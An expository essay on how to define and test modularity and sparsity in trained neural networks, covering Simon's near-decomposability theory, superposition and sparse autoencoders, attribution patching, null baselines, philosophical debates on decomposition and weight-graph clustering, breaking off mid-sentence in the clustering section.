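# Modularity and sparsity of computation in trained neural networks, and how to test for it

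## What modularity and sparsity mean in a neural network

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs fit the data. The activations are the numbers that pass through the units on a given input. Modularity is the degree to which a network's parts fall into groups, called modules, whose members affect one another strongly and the rest of the network weakly. Coupling is how much a change in one part changes another. Sparsity is how few connections, active units or dependencies there are, regardless of how they are grouped.

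Modularity makes a network easier to understand because it leaves fewer interactions to study. A thousand parts have 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts fall into ten modules of a hundred, only 49,500 of those pairs lie inside a module, and a person who wants to understand one module can mostly ignore the other nine. This works as long as the couplings between modules are weak, even if they are not zero. The economist Herbert Simon named this condition near-decomposability.

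Modularity also makes a network easier to edit. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that if two functions of a network use separate weights, changing the weights behind one doesn't affect the other. Another argument for modularity is safety. Testing only inputs and outputs will miss a bad behaviour if the input that triggers it is rare enough. In a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Nina, who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, compared a modular description of a network to well-organised source code, which people can check function by function.

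### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are called neurons, and maps them back to a vector of the original size.

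Every layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. After $L$ layers the stream holds

$$x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_L(x_{L-1}),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $f_l$ is the work of layer $l$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. What layer 2 adds is still in the sum at layer 40 unless some layer in between subtracts it. So any layer can act directly on any later one, and the product $W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}} W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$, which the authors call virtual weights, gives the strength of that link.

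The architecture allows these products to be zero but does not require it. A head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, so two heads can use subspaces that do not overlap. However, one MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, upstream neurons outnumber the dimensions available to carry their results by 100 to 1. We therefore have to measure whether a trained transformer has modules.

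### Three kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are zero, regardless of the input. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input, which can happen even when every weight is nonzero. Computational sparsity means that each intermediate quantity depends on few earlier ones.

Weight sparsity guarantees computational sparsity only across a single layer. If every unit has four inputs, a unit five layers up can depend on $4^5 = 1{,}024$ units at the bottom. Computation can also be sparser than the weights, because a neuron that is switched off on some input passes no small changes along, whatever its weights. Researchers therefore often measure dependence directly with the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at one input.

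None of this involves groups. Take six units, and let the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ be the strength with which unit $j$ acts on unit $i$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&0&1&0\\1&0&1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&.05&.05&.05\\1&1&1&.05&.05&.05\\1&1&1&.05&.05&.05\\.05&.05&.05&1&1&1\\.05&.05&.05&1&1&1\\.05&.05&.05&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

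Two thirds of $A$ is zero, but its links are scattered, and no division into two halves keeps more than six of the twelve links inside. $B$ has no zeros at all and has two obvious modules. A standard score makes the contrast exact:

$$Q=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}.$$

Here $M$ is the total connection strength, $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 when units $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise, and $P_{ij}$ is the expected strength between them if the links were rewired at random while each unit kept its total strength. $B$ is not sparse, but it is modular, with a $Q$ of 0.45 out of a possible 0.5 for two equal groups. $A$ is sparse, but no division into two groups gives a $Q$ above zero, so it has no modules.

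### Structure and function

$Q$ measures structural modularity, which concerns how the parts of a network are connected. Functional modularity is the extent to which different groups of parts do different jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity in a toy network. The network had two densely connected modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The correct output depended on whether the two digits had the same parity, so in principle each module could recognise its own digit and send the other only "odd" or "even".

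The authors varied the fraction $p$ of possible links between the modules, which fixes $Q=(1-p)/2(1+p)$. They then measured specialisation by reading digits out of each module's state, by silencing one module, and by correlating states while one digit stayed the same. Even above $Q=0.4$ the modules specialised only weakly. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module (Béna and Goodman, 2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*), two of the three measures did not start to rise until $Q$ passed 0.49. A network wired like $B$ could easily have almost no division of labour. These results come from one small architecture and one task, so they do not show how often structure and function fail to match in language models, but they do rule out inferring function from structure.

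Csordás and colleagues define modules by function instead. They freeze a trained network and learn a binary mask that keeps only the weights needed for a chosen task, and those weights are the module. They mask weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights, so a cluster of neurons need not correspond to any function. In one experiment, a feedforward network learned to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$. Deleting the weights needed for the first sum cut its accuracy on that sum to 20 percent but left its accuracy on the second at 94 percent. The separation is real, but the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, which made it more likely. The result is also a bit disappointing, because the network learned addition twice instead of reusing one module. Csordás and colleagues therefore treat specialisation (different modules for different functions)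 and reuse (one module for the same function wherever it occurs) as separate questions.

### The choice of basis

All the definitions above presuppose a list of parts, and the neurons may be the wrong list. Consider the map

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output unit depends on both input units. But $W$ multiplies the direction $(1,1)$ by 4 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 2, so the input's component along one direction does not affect the output's component along the other. Whether the computation is dense or splits into two independent parts therefore depends on the basis, which is the set of directions used to write down the activations.

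The problem is acute for the residual stream, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. MLP neurons are more natural units, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they are still poor units in practice. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads have the same defect and that whole layers are too coarse.

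One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, but rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse ones, though they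 say it is unclear how far the toy results carry over. If the conjecture is right, a network's features could form clean modules even when its neurons do not.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those features. It is a second, wider model trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions, or latents:

$$z=\sigma(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h = Dz+c.$$

Training rewards a small error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ and a $z$ with few nonzero entries, so the sparsity of the latents comes partly from the researcher's choice of objective. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents are the network's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions, in which two common SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only three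 of the directions. Reconstruction is also lossy in large models. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE spliced into it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Transcoders apply the idea behind SAEs to a computation instead of an activation. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output, using a wide layer of latents of which few are active. This makes links between latents simple to calculate. The direct effect of latent $i$ on an active latent $i'$ in a later layer is $z_i\,\langle D_i,u_{i'}\rangle$, where $D_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the stream and $u_{i'}$ is the direction to which latent $i'$ responds. Only $z_i$ varies with the input, since the inner product depends only on the transcoder's weights. Shi and colleagues stress that a link found in the transcoder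 holds for the original model only as far as the approximation is accurate.

### Ablation and attribution patching

Researchers can learn what part of a network does by ablating it. They replace its activations with zero, with their average, or with their values from another input, and record what the network then gets wrong. An advantage of using values from another input is that the network actually produces each of them.

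Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use pairs of prompts for this. In one pair the original is "the key", which calls for "is", and the alternative is "the keys", which calls for "are". Run the model on both and record every neuron. Then run the original again with one neuron set to its value from the alternative, and see how far the model's score for "is" over "are" drops. If $M$ is that score, $a$ the neuron's original activation and $\delta$ the change, the effect is

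$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a).$$

This takes a separate run for every neuron, which is hopeless when there are millions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the slope of $M$:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.4 on "the key" to 1.6 on "the keys", and the slope is $-0.5$. The estimated effect is $1.2\times(-0.5)=-0.6$. According to *AtP* (2024), the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate this effect for every neuron on one pair of prompts.

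Attribution patching estimates effects from a slope, so it is reliable only where the curve is nearly straight. When *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with true effects for the links between components, the correlation was weak ($R^2=0.27$), and the estimates were about twice the true size. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to curvature, the next term of the expansion, which one extra calculation can correct. The error may also be quite local. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds 80 percent of it in four components. The sensible use of the method is to draw up a shortlist for ablation.

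### Null baselines

Suppose an algorithm sorts a network's neurons into groups and finds 60 percent of the connection strength inside them. To judge whether that is high, we need to run the same algorithm on a network that has no modules. The algorithm picks the highest-scoring of many possible groupings, and even in random wiring some groupings score above average by chance. The value that a measure takes on such a comparison network is its null baseline.

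One way to build the comparison is to shuffle the weights within each layer. This preserves the weight values, and therefore the weight sparsity, but destroys their learned arrangement. If the real network is more modular than the shuffled one, sparsity alone cannot explain the difference. The term $P_{ij}$ in $Q$ provides a similar baseline by formula.

Another comparison is with a re-initialised network, which keeps the architecture but replaces the trained weights with random starting values. This catches structure that the method of analysis produces by itself. Béna and Goodman warn that trained masks find well-performing subnetworks even in random networks, and they checked that masks did substantially better on trained ones. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports that SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer scored 0.48 on how well their latents matched properties of the board,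 against 0.11 on an untrained copy. In the same chess study, though, simple classifiers could read castling rights from an untrained model with a score of 0.89, apparently because castling rights are correlated with the move number.

For both ablation and overlap, the natural comparison is a random set of equal size. Ablation needs this baseline because deleting any thousand neurons will hurt something. For overlap, chance agreement is so small that almost any measured overlap exceeds it. If 0.1 percent of the neurons are selected for each of two tasks, the share that Han and colleagues use, two random sets of that size have an expected Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of about 0.05 percent. A real overlap of 1 percent is therefore twenty times chance. But if both tasks' neurons come from the same tenth of the network, such as a few late layers, random sets from that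 tenth already overlap by about 0.5 percent, so the real overlap is only twice what chance would produce there.

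## What the theory of nearly decomposable systems predicts

Economists often study one market at a time, even though every price in an economy slightly affects every other. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked out when it is safe to ignore such weak links. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that the same mathematics describes organisms, molecules and organisations, and helps to explain why people can understand them. If trained neural networks are also nearly decomposable, the theory makes fairly specific predictions about what we should find inside them.

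### The Simon-Ando result

We can represent a system of $n$ variables as an $n\times n$ matrix whose entries measure how strongly the variables act on one another. The system is nearly decomposable if we can order the variables so that all the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Each block is a subsystem. Simon states that in the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and that in the long run the others affect it only through some aggregate of their variables, such as an average.

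His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, the partitions between the cubicles in a room insulate badly, and every cubicle has a thermometer. Take the smallest such building, with two rooms of two cubicles each. Let heat flow at a rate of 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms (the numbers are illustrative, not Simon's):

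$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&.01&.01\\1&0&.01&.01\\.01&.01&0&1\\.01&.01&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_j R_{ij}\,(T_j-T_i).$$

$T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$, and cubicles 1 and 2 share room A. Subtracting the equation for $T_2$ from the one for $T_1$, and then doing the same with the two room averages, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(T_1-T_2)=-2.02\,(T_1-T_2),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\bar T_A-\bar T_B)=-0.04\,(\bar T_A-\bar T_B).$$

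Differences inside a room therefore shrink about fifty times faster than differences between rooms. Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in room A and at 20 and 0 degrees in room B. After 2 units of time, the 20-degree gap inside each room has shrunk to 0.35 degrees, while the gap between the room averages has only shrunk from 10 degrees to 9.2. That gap takes about 100 units to fall below 0.2 degrees. Ignoring room B entirely would give a decay rate of 2 instead of 2.02 for the gap inside room A, a 1 percent error. From time 2 onwards, one thermometer per room is enough, because the two cubicles in each room are at almost the same temperature.

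Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, sets out the general argument for systems that move in steps. The state $x(t)$ is a list of probabilities, and each step multiplies it by a matrix:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)\,Q,\qquad Q=Q^*+\varepsilon C.$$

$Q^*$ has no links between blocks, and $\varepsilon C$ adds weak ones. Any starting state is a mixture of patterns, each of which $Q$ multiplies by its own factor (an eigenvalue of $Q$) at every step. Without links between blocks, each block has one pattern with a factor of exactly 1, which is its equilibrium, and its other patterns shrink. With weak links, one factor stays at 1, for the equilibrium of the whole system, and the other factors of 1 fall slightly. The factors of the shrinking patterns hardly change.

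This produces fast patterns inside the blocks and a few slow ones between them. The fast patterns die out after a time that barely depends on $\varepsilon$, while the slow ones take longer to change as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Once the fast patterns have died out, each block has settled internally, but the system as a whole has not. From then on, the variables in a block keep nearly constant ratios to one another, so we can describe the whole system with one number per block. For any accuracy we want, some nonzero $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but we can't tell from the theorem whether 0.01 is small enough for a particular system.

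Courtois also extends the theory to blocks that contain smaller blocks, with a separate time scale for each level, and to systems in which one subsystem may drive another strongly as long as the feedback is weak. Ando and the economist Franklin Fisher proved that in this second case the system still behaves in the short run as if there were no feedback, and that the feedback matters later only through aggregates. A network in which one module passes its output to the next could therefore fit the extended theory even if the first module strongly affects the second.

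### The watchmakers

Simon concedes that near-decomposability is a strong property and that almost none of the systems one can imagine have it. But he thinks it is common in nature, and he uses a parable to explain why.

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and both have to put down their work whenever the phone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a phone call costs him only the subassembly in his hands. Suppose the chance of a call while either man adds a part is 0.01. Tempus finishes a watch in only $0.99^{1000}$ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million. Hora finishes a subassembly in $0.99^{10}$ of his, or about nine in ten. On the other hand, Hora has 111 subassemblies to finish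 for each watch. A call costs Tempus about 100 parts on average and Hora about 5. Simon multiplies the three ratios:

$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}}\approx 4{,}000.$$

By this rough estimate, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. On the same assumptions, the exact expected times are about 2.3 million part-additions for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon, who doesn't take the number seriously either, argues that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms along the way, so that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." By a hierarchy he means a system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not one of them controls the others.

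Simon gives a similar example about search. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, he needs about 500, because the clicks let him keep partial progress, as stable subassemblies do for Hora.

Simon also suggests that hierarchies may seem so common because we overlook complex systems that aren't hierarchic. If important systems of this kind exist, he writes, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because calculating all their interactions would exceed our memory and computing power. He leaves open whether this is why the world looks hierarchic, or whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic. Similarly, a researcher who looks for modules in a neural network and reports the ones that make sense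 may have found only the part of the network that is easy to describe.

### Five predictions for a trained network

Simon opened his paper by warning that analogies between very different systems can mislead. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, credits him with finding similarities that go well beyond metaphor, but Simon's examples don't include trained neural networks. The translation to neural networks below and the calculations that test it are therefore extrapolations from his theory.

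Depth takes the place of time. Let $x_l$ stand for the residual stream at all token positions after layer $l$. A small change $\delta_{l-1}$ in the stream before layer $l$ becomes

$$\delta_l=(I+J_l)\,\delta_{l-1}$$

after it, where $J_l$ is the layer's Jacobian and the identity matrix $I$ is there because the layer adds its output to what was already in the stream. Now suppose that in some basis $I+J_l=D_l+\varepsilon C_l$, where $D_l$ consists of the same diagonal blocks at every layer. This is the counterpart of Courtois's $Q$, and it suggests five predictions.

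1. Coupling is strong within groups and weak across them. The Jacobians have large entries inside the blocks and small ones elsewhere, and the contrast is greater than in a comparison network with shuffled or random weights.

2. Over a few layers, we can study a module alone. If we hold the rest of the network at typical values, what the module does should hardly change.

3. Over many layers, other modules matter only through a few summary quantities. If a module that parses grammar affects one that does arithmetic thirty layers later, it should do so through a couple of numbers, and the details of the parse should make no difference.

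4. Modules nest. Simon's example is chemistry, where covalent bonds have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. If we count only the covalent bonds we get molecules, and if we count the weaker bonds too we get larger structures made of molecules. In a network, lowering the threshold for what counts as a link should likewise merge small modules into larger ones, level by level.

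5. Damage stays local. Deleting part of a module should hurt the jobs of that module much more than the jobs of others, just as a phone call costs Hora only one subassembly.

One of these predictions can hold while another fails. Béna and Goodman built toy networks with weak coupling between groups, but the groups specialized only weakly. Weak coupling alone therefore doesn't guarantee that damage to one group will have only local effects. The groups must also do different jobs.

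Nesting is hard to test because the analyst has to choose the thresholds. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that the matrices of real systems usually lack the tidy block form of Simon's building. Yang therefore splits the matrix by order of magnitude and looks for connected groups at each level, starting with the strongest links. The analyst still has to judge which differences in strength count as a new order of magnitude, and Yang recommends the method for practical problems rather than for scientific discovery. With that much freedom, an analyst could find nested groups in almost any neural network, so finding them is evidence of nesting only if the same cut-offs find far fewer in a shuffled copy of the network.

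### How weak couplings add up

A coupling of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it acts at every layer. Take two modules, describe each by a single number, and let every layer multiply the pair by

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s carry each module's number forward and the $\varepsilon$s leak a little of it into the other module. After $L$ layers, the influence of the other module's starting value, relative to that of the module's own, is

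$$\frac{(M^L)_{12}}{(M^L)_{11}}=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^L-(1-\varepsilon)^L}{(1+\varepsilon)^L+(1-\varepsilon)^L}\approx\tanh(L\varepsilon).$$

The function $\tanh x$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small and levels off at 1 as $x$ grows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the ratio is 0.05 after five layers and 0.66 after eighty. The two modules are therefore nearly separate over five layers, consistent with the second prediction, but heavily mixed by the end of a deep model. Keeping the ratio below 0.1 over eighty layers would require a coupling below about 0.00125.

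Leakage between modules has more effect when there are more modules. If there are ten, and each leaks 0.01 into each of the others, then after ten layers the other nine together have 1.25 times as much influence on a module as its own starting value does. Simon's $\varepsilon$ limits each entry outside the blocks, but the effect depends on their sum, which can be large in a large network because there are so many entries.

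The calculation assumes that every leak has the same sign. If the sign varies at random from layer to layer, most of the leaks cancel, and the typical ratio for two modules after eighty layers is only about 0.09. To find out whether weak couplings accumulate in a real model, we would therefore have to measure the effect of one module on another across the whole stretch of layers we care about, not just at a single layer.

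None of this contradicts the Simon-Ando result, which allows long-run influence between modules if it passes through aggregates. But aggregates are enough only once the differences within a module have died out. Heat evens out within a room, for example, so after a while the average temperature is enough to describe the room. A transformer has no such tendency built in, since the residual stream carries everything forward until some layer removes it. If a difference inside a module is multiplied by 0.6 at each layer, less than 1 percent of it is left after ten layers, and an aggregate is enough to describe the module. If it is multiplied by 0.99, about 90 percent is left, and a module that holds a hundred numbers can influence the others in a hundred different ways.

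A narrow interface might still arise because the other modules don't need the details. In Béna and Goodman's task, for example, each module needed to know only whether the other's digit was odd or even. But such an interface would result from the task, and Simon's theory gives us no reason to expect it in general.

The theorem also requires the same matrix at every step, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights. Suppose one layer mixes unit 1 with unit 2 and unit 3 with unit 4, and the next layer mixes 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each layer splits perfectly into two independent halves, yet after both layers every unit depends on all four inputs. So we have to find the modules in each layer and also check that they stay the same from one layer to the next.

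### Inputs, the shared stream and training

The couplings between rooms in Simon's building are fixed, but those in a transformer change with the text, because attention links different tokens and different neurons are active on different inputs. Suppose two modules have a coupling of 0.001 on 99 percent of inputs and of 1 on the remaining 1 percent. The average is 0.011, which looks like weak coupling, but on one input in a hundred the modules aren't separate at all. Those inputs are the ones that matter to someone who wants to rule out rare bad behaviour. A useful test would therefore report the distribution of couplings over inputs and check whether the division into modules stays the same.

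Simon encountered a problem like that of the shared residual stream. He found that an economy is nearly decomposable except for its consumption subsystem, which is strongly linked to most of the others, and he relaxed the definition slightly to allow for it. The residual stream similarly connects the layers of a transformer. Layers that use separate directions in the stream need not interact, but most transformers rescale it to a standard size before each layer reads it, so a large write in one direction shrinks what later layers read in all the others. This effect is global, but it depends on a single number, the size of the vector, and to that extent it is the kind of aggregate dependence Simon described.

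The analogy is weakest in explaining how modules arise. A half-trained network doesn't fall to pieces when training is interrupted, whether or not it has subassemblies. If the power fails, the engineers restart from the last saved copy and lose only the work since then. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts all the weights together. Training therefore resembles the clicking safe more than the watch, because each weight gets its own signal of progress. Unlike a dial's click, however, each weight's signal depends on all the other weights.

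A weaker version of Simon's argument might still hold. If two skills use the same weights, an update that improves one can damage the other, and later updates have to repair the damage. Skills with separate weights would avoid this problem. But work on superposition suggests that networks tolerate a good deal of interference between features that are rarely active together, so it's unclear how strongly training would favor separate weights. Other proposed sources of modularity, such as training goals that change over time or a penalty on connections, don't depend on Simon's watchmaker argument.

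The theory describes what a nearly decomposable network would look like, but it gives very little reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. A positive result would therefore need some other explanation, which makes the predictions more interesting to test.

### Compositional sparsity

Simon also proposed a generalisation of near-decomposability, the "empty world hypothesis", which holds that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. A tolerable description can therefore leave out nearly all possible interactions, and the remaining ones need not form groups. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) defends a theory of neural networks that is close to this idea but has a quite different foundation from Simon's parable of the watchmakers.

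Poggio calls a function compositionally sparse if we can build it from simpler functions that each take at most $k$ inputs, where $k$ stays the same however many inputs the whole function has. He argues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, where "efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the length of the input and of the number of digits of precision. His argument is roughly that a computer works in elementary steps that each involve only a few quantities. If the program is efficient, there aren't too many steps, and we can lay them out as a graph with arrows from earlier results to later ones. Replacing each step with a small piece of neural network then gives a deep network with sparse connections that approximates the function as closely as we like.

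Compositional sparsity can greatly reduce the number of parameters a network needs. To approximate a general function of $n$ inputs with error $\eta$, a network needs on the order of $\eta^{-n/s}$ parameters, where $s$ measures how smooth the function is. For $n=1{,}000$, $\eta=0.1$ and $s=1$, this is $10^{1000}$. If the function is compositionally sparse, $k$ replaces $n$ in the exponent, and for $k=2$ the formula gives 100, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of pieces. Poggio thinks this is why networks can learn functions with very many inputs.

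He predicts from the theory that, with the rows and columns in a suitable order, the weight matrices of a transformer's MLP layer should need only about $k$ nonzero entries in each row or column, however wide the model is. It should therefore be possible to delete most of the weights with little further training and little loss of accuracy.

This prediction is about sparsity, not modules. Of the two six-unit matrices introduced earlier, Poggio's theory predicts something like $A$, and Simon's predicts something like $B$. A trained network could have both properties, or neither.

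Poggio's prediction that the trained network is sparse doesn't follow from his theorem, which shows only that some sparse network computes the function. For example, a sum of a thousand numbers can be built from 999 two-input additions, but a single unit with a thousand connections computes it just as well, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would favor the additions. We can also break down a layer that multiplies its input by a dense $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix into about 17 million multiplications and a similar number of additions, each with two inputs. At that level every transformer is compositionally sparse, including one with random weights, so we can't use the property to learn anything about what training has done.

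Poggio concedes that the sparse structure may not be explicit in a trained model, and that gradient descent often needs a dense network with many more parameters than the solution requires. These concessions are reasonable, but with them, a network with irreducibly dense weights would refute only the prediction about MLP layers, not the theorem. The interesting version of the claim is that a trained network has few dependencies between meaningful quantities, such as learned features, and fewer than an untrained network has. The theorem does not imply this version, which therefore needs separate evidence.

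### Whether we may assume that a network comes apart

Some philosophers object to the assumption, shared by both theories, that a network has parts we can usefully study one by one. This assumption has long been disputed in biology and the study of the mind.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson placed systems on a continuum from aggregates, which can be completely separated into parts, to integrated systems, which can't be separated at all. Nearly decomposable systems lie in between. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes two strategies that Bechtel and Richardson identify in the sciences. In decomposition, researchers split what a system does into simpler operations, and in localisation they look for the part that carries out each operation. Both are heuristics, so researchers can start with a guess about the parts and revise it as they learn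 more, without first knowing that the system is decomposable.

Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, thinks that scientists in practice assume decomposability, and that this assumption is false for the brain. His main example is the theory, which large brain simulation projects relied on, that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, the column, which performs the same basic calculation everywhere. According to Schierwagen, nobody has found the circuit that performs this calculation, the number and types of neurons per column vary, and some species have no columns. He adds that one function may involve many scattered parts, each of which may also serve other functions. He also points out that very different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour, so we can't infer the organisation from behaviour alone.

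Schierwagen adds two general arguments. The biologist Richard Levins held that when the parts of a system have evolved together, it may no longer be clear what the proper parts are, and there may be many ways to divide the system. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined a complex system as one that has models no computer can simulate, and argued that taking such a system apart destroys what made it complex. Schierwagen concludes that brains are complex in this sense and that reverse engineering them must fail.

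Rosen's argument doesn't apply to neural networks. A transformer is a computer program, so a computer can simulate it exactly, which makes it simple by Rosen's definition. But a computable system can still be impossible to divide. Multiplication by a dense random matrix, for example, is computable but has no modules. Levins's argument applies much better. Training adjusts all the weights of a network together, as evolution did with the parts of an organism, and polysemantic neurons are a problem because they are the obvious parts of a network but not the proper ones.

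Even if behaviour doesn't reveal organisation, researchers who study a neural network are in a far better position than neuroscientists, because they can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. They don't have to guess the mechanism from behaviour alone, but they still have to decide which parts to look at.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted that a map of a program's units explains much when the units are tiny, simple and extremely numerous, as they are in neural networks. Rabiza replies that researchers can map larger units instead, and cites work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI traced how its early layers detect curves, grouped the neurons into families, and then set the weights of a blank network by hand according to their account. The artificial curve detectors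 behaved much like the trained ones. Rebuilding a part from its description is a demanding test, so this is good evidence that the description captured what mattered. But the work covers one orderly circuit in one vision model. It shows that some parts of some networks can be separated from the rest, which is a weaker claim than that a whole network is nearly decomposable.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that we should study large networks as biologists study organisms, by decomposition, localisation and systematic experiments. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, but it made sense once researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing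 and to its written name. The example supports the strategy but counts against expecting clean modules, since seeing objects and reading words were not separate in CLIP. Decomposition can be worth trying even when a system turns out to be poorly decomposable, because we learn from the failure where the parts interact.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks have parts but that there need not be one true way to divide them. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one true level. The paper applies the same reasoning to feature splitting, where several latents in a larger sparse autoencoder replace a single latent in a smaller one. Many researchers regard this as a defect because they assume that the network has a definite list of features. If there is no such list, a coarse set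 and a fine set may both be useful, and we should judge each by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the model.

Simon could agree with much of this. He says that where we stop subdividing a system is somewhat arbitrary, and because modules are nested, several divisions can be correct at once. But some divisions are still better than others, because once we have chosen a basis and a measure of coupling, the sizes of the couplings are facts about the network. In matrix $B$, the division into units 1 to 3 and units 4 to 6 has a $Q$ of 0.45. If we swap units 3 and 4, $Q$ drops to 0.05. Someone might have a good reason to be interested in units 1, 2 and 4, but they couldn't study those three while ignoring the rest.

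## Clustering the graph of weights

The oldest test for modularity treats a network's weights as a graph and looks for the best way to divide it into groups, with strong coupling within groups and weak coupling across them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The test uses only the weights, so it doesn't require choosing a dataset or running the network.

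### The normalised cut

A good division keeps the strong edges inside groups and cuts only weak ones. It isn't enough to minimise the total strength of the cut edges, because the cheapest cut is often to split off one neuron that has hardly any connections. The normalised cut, or n-cut, corrects for this by dividing by the size of each group:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

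Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that lead out of group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge strengths of all the neurons in the group. A group with only one neuron contributes 1, the worst possible value, because all its edges lead out of the group.

If we pick one of the $k$ groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the edge leads out of the group. With 12 groups, an n-cut of 9 means that, on average, three quarters of a group's connection strength is with the rest of the network.

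Take two input neurons (the rows) and two output neurons (the columns), and compare these weights:
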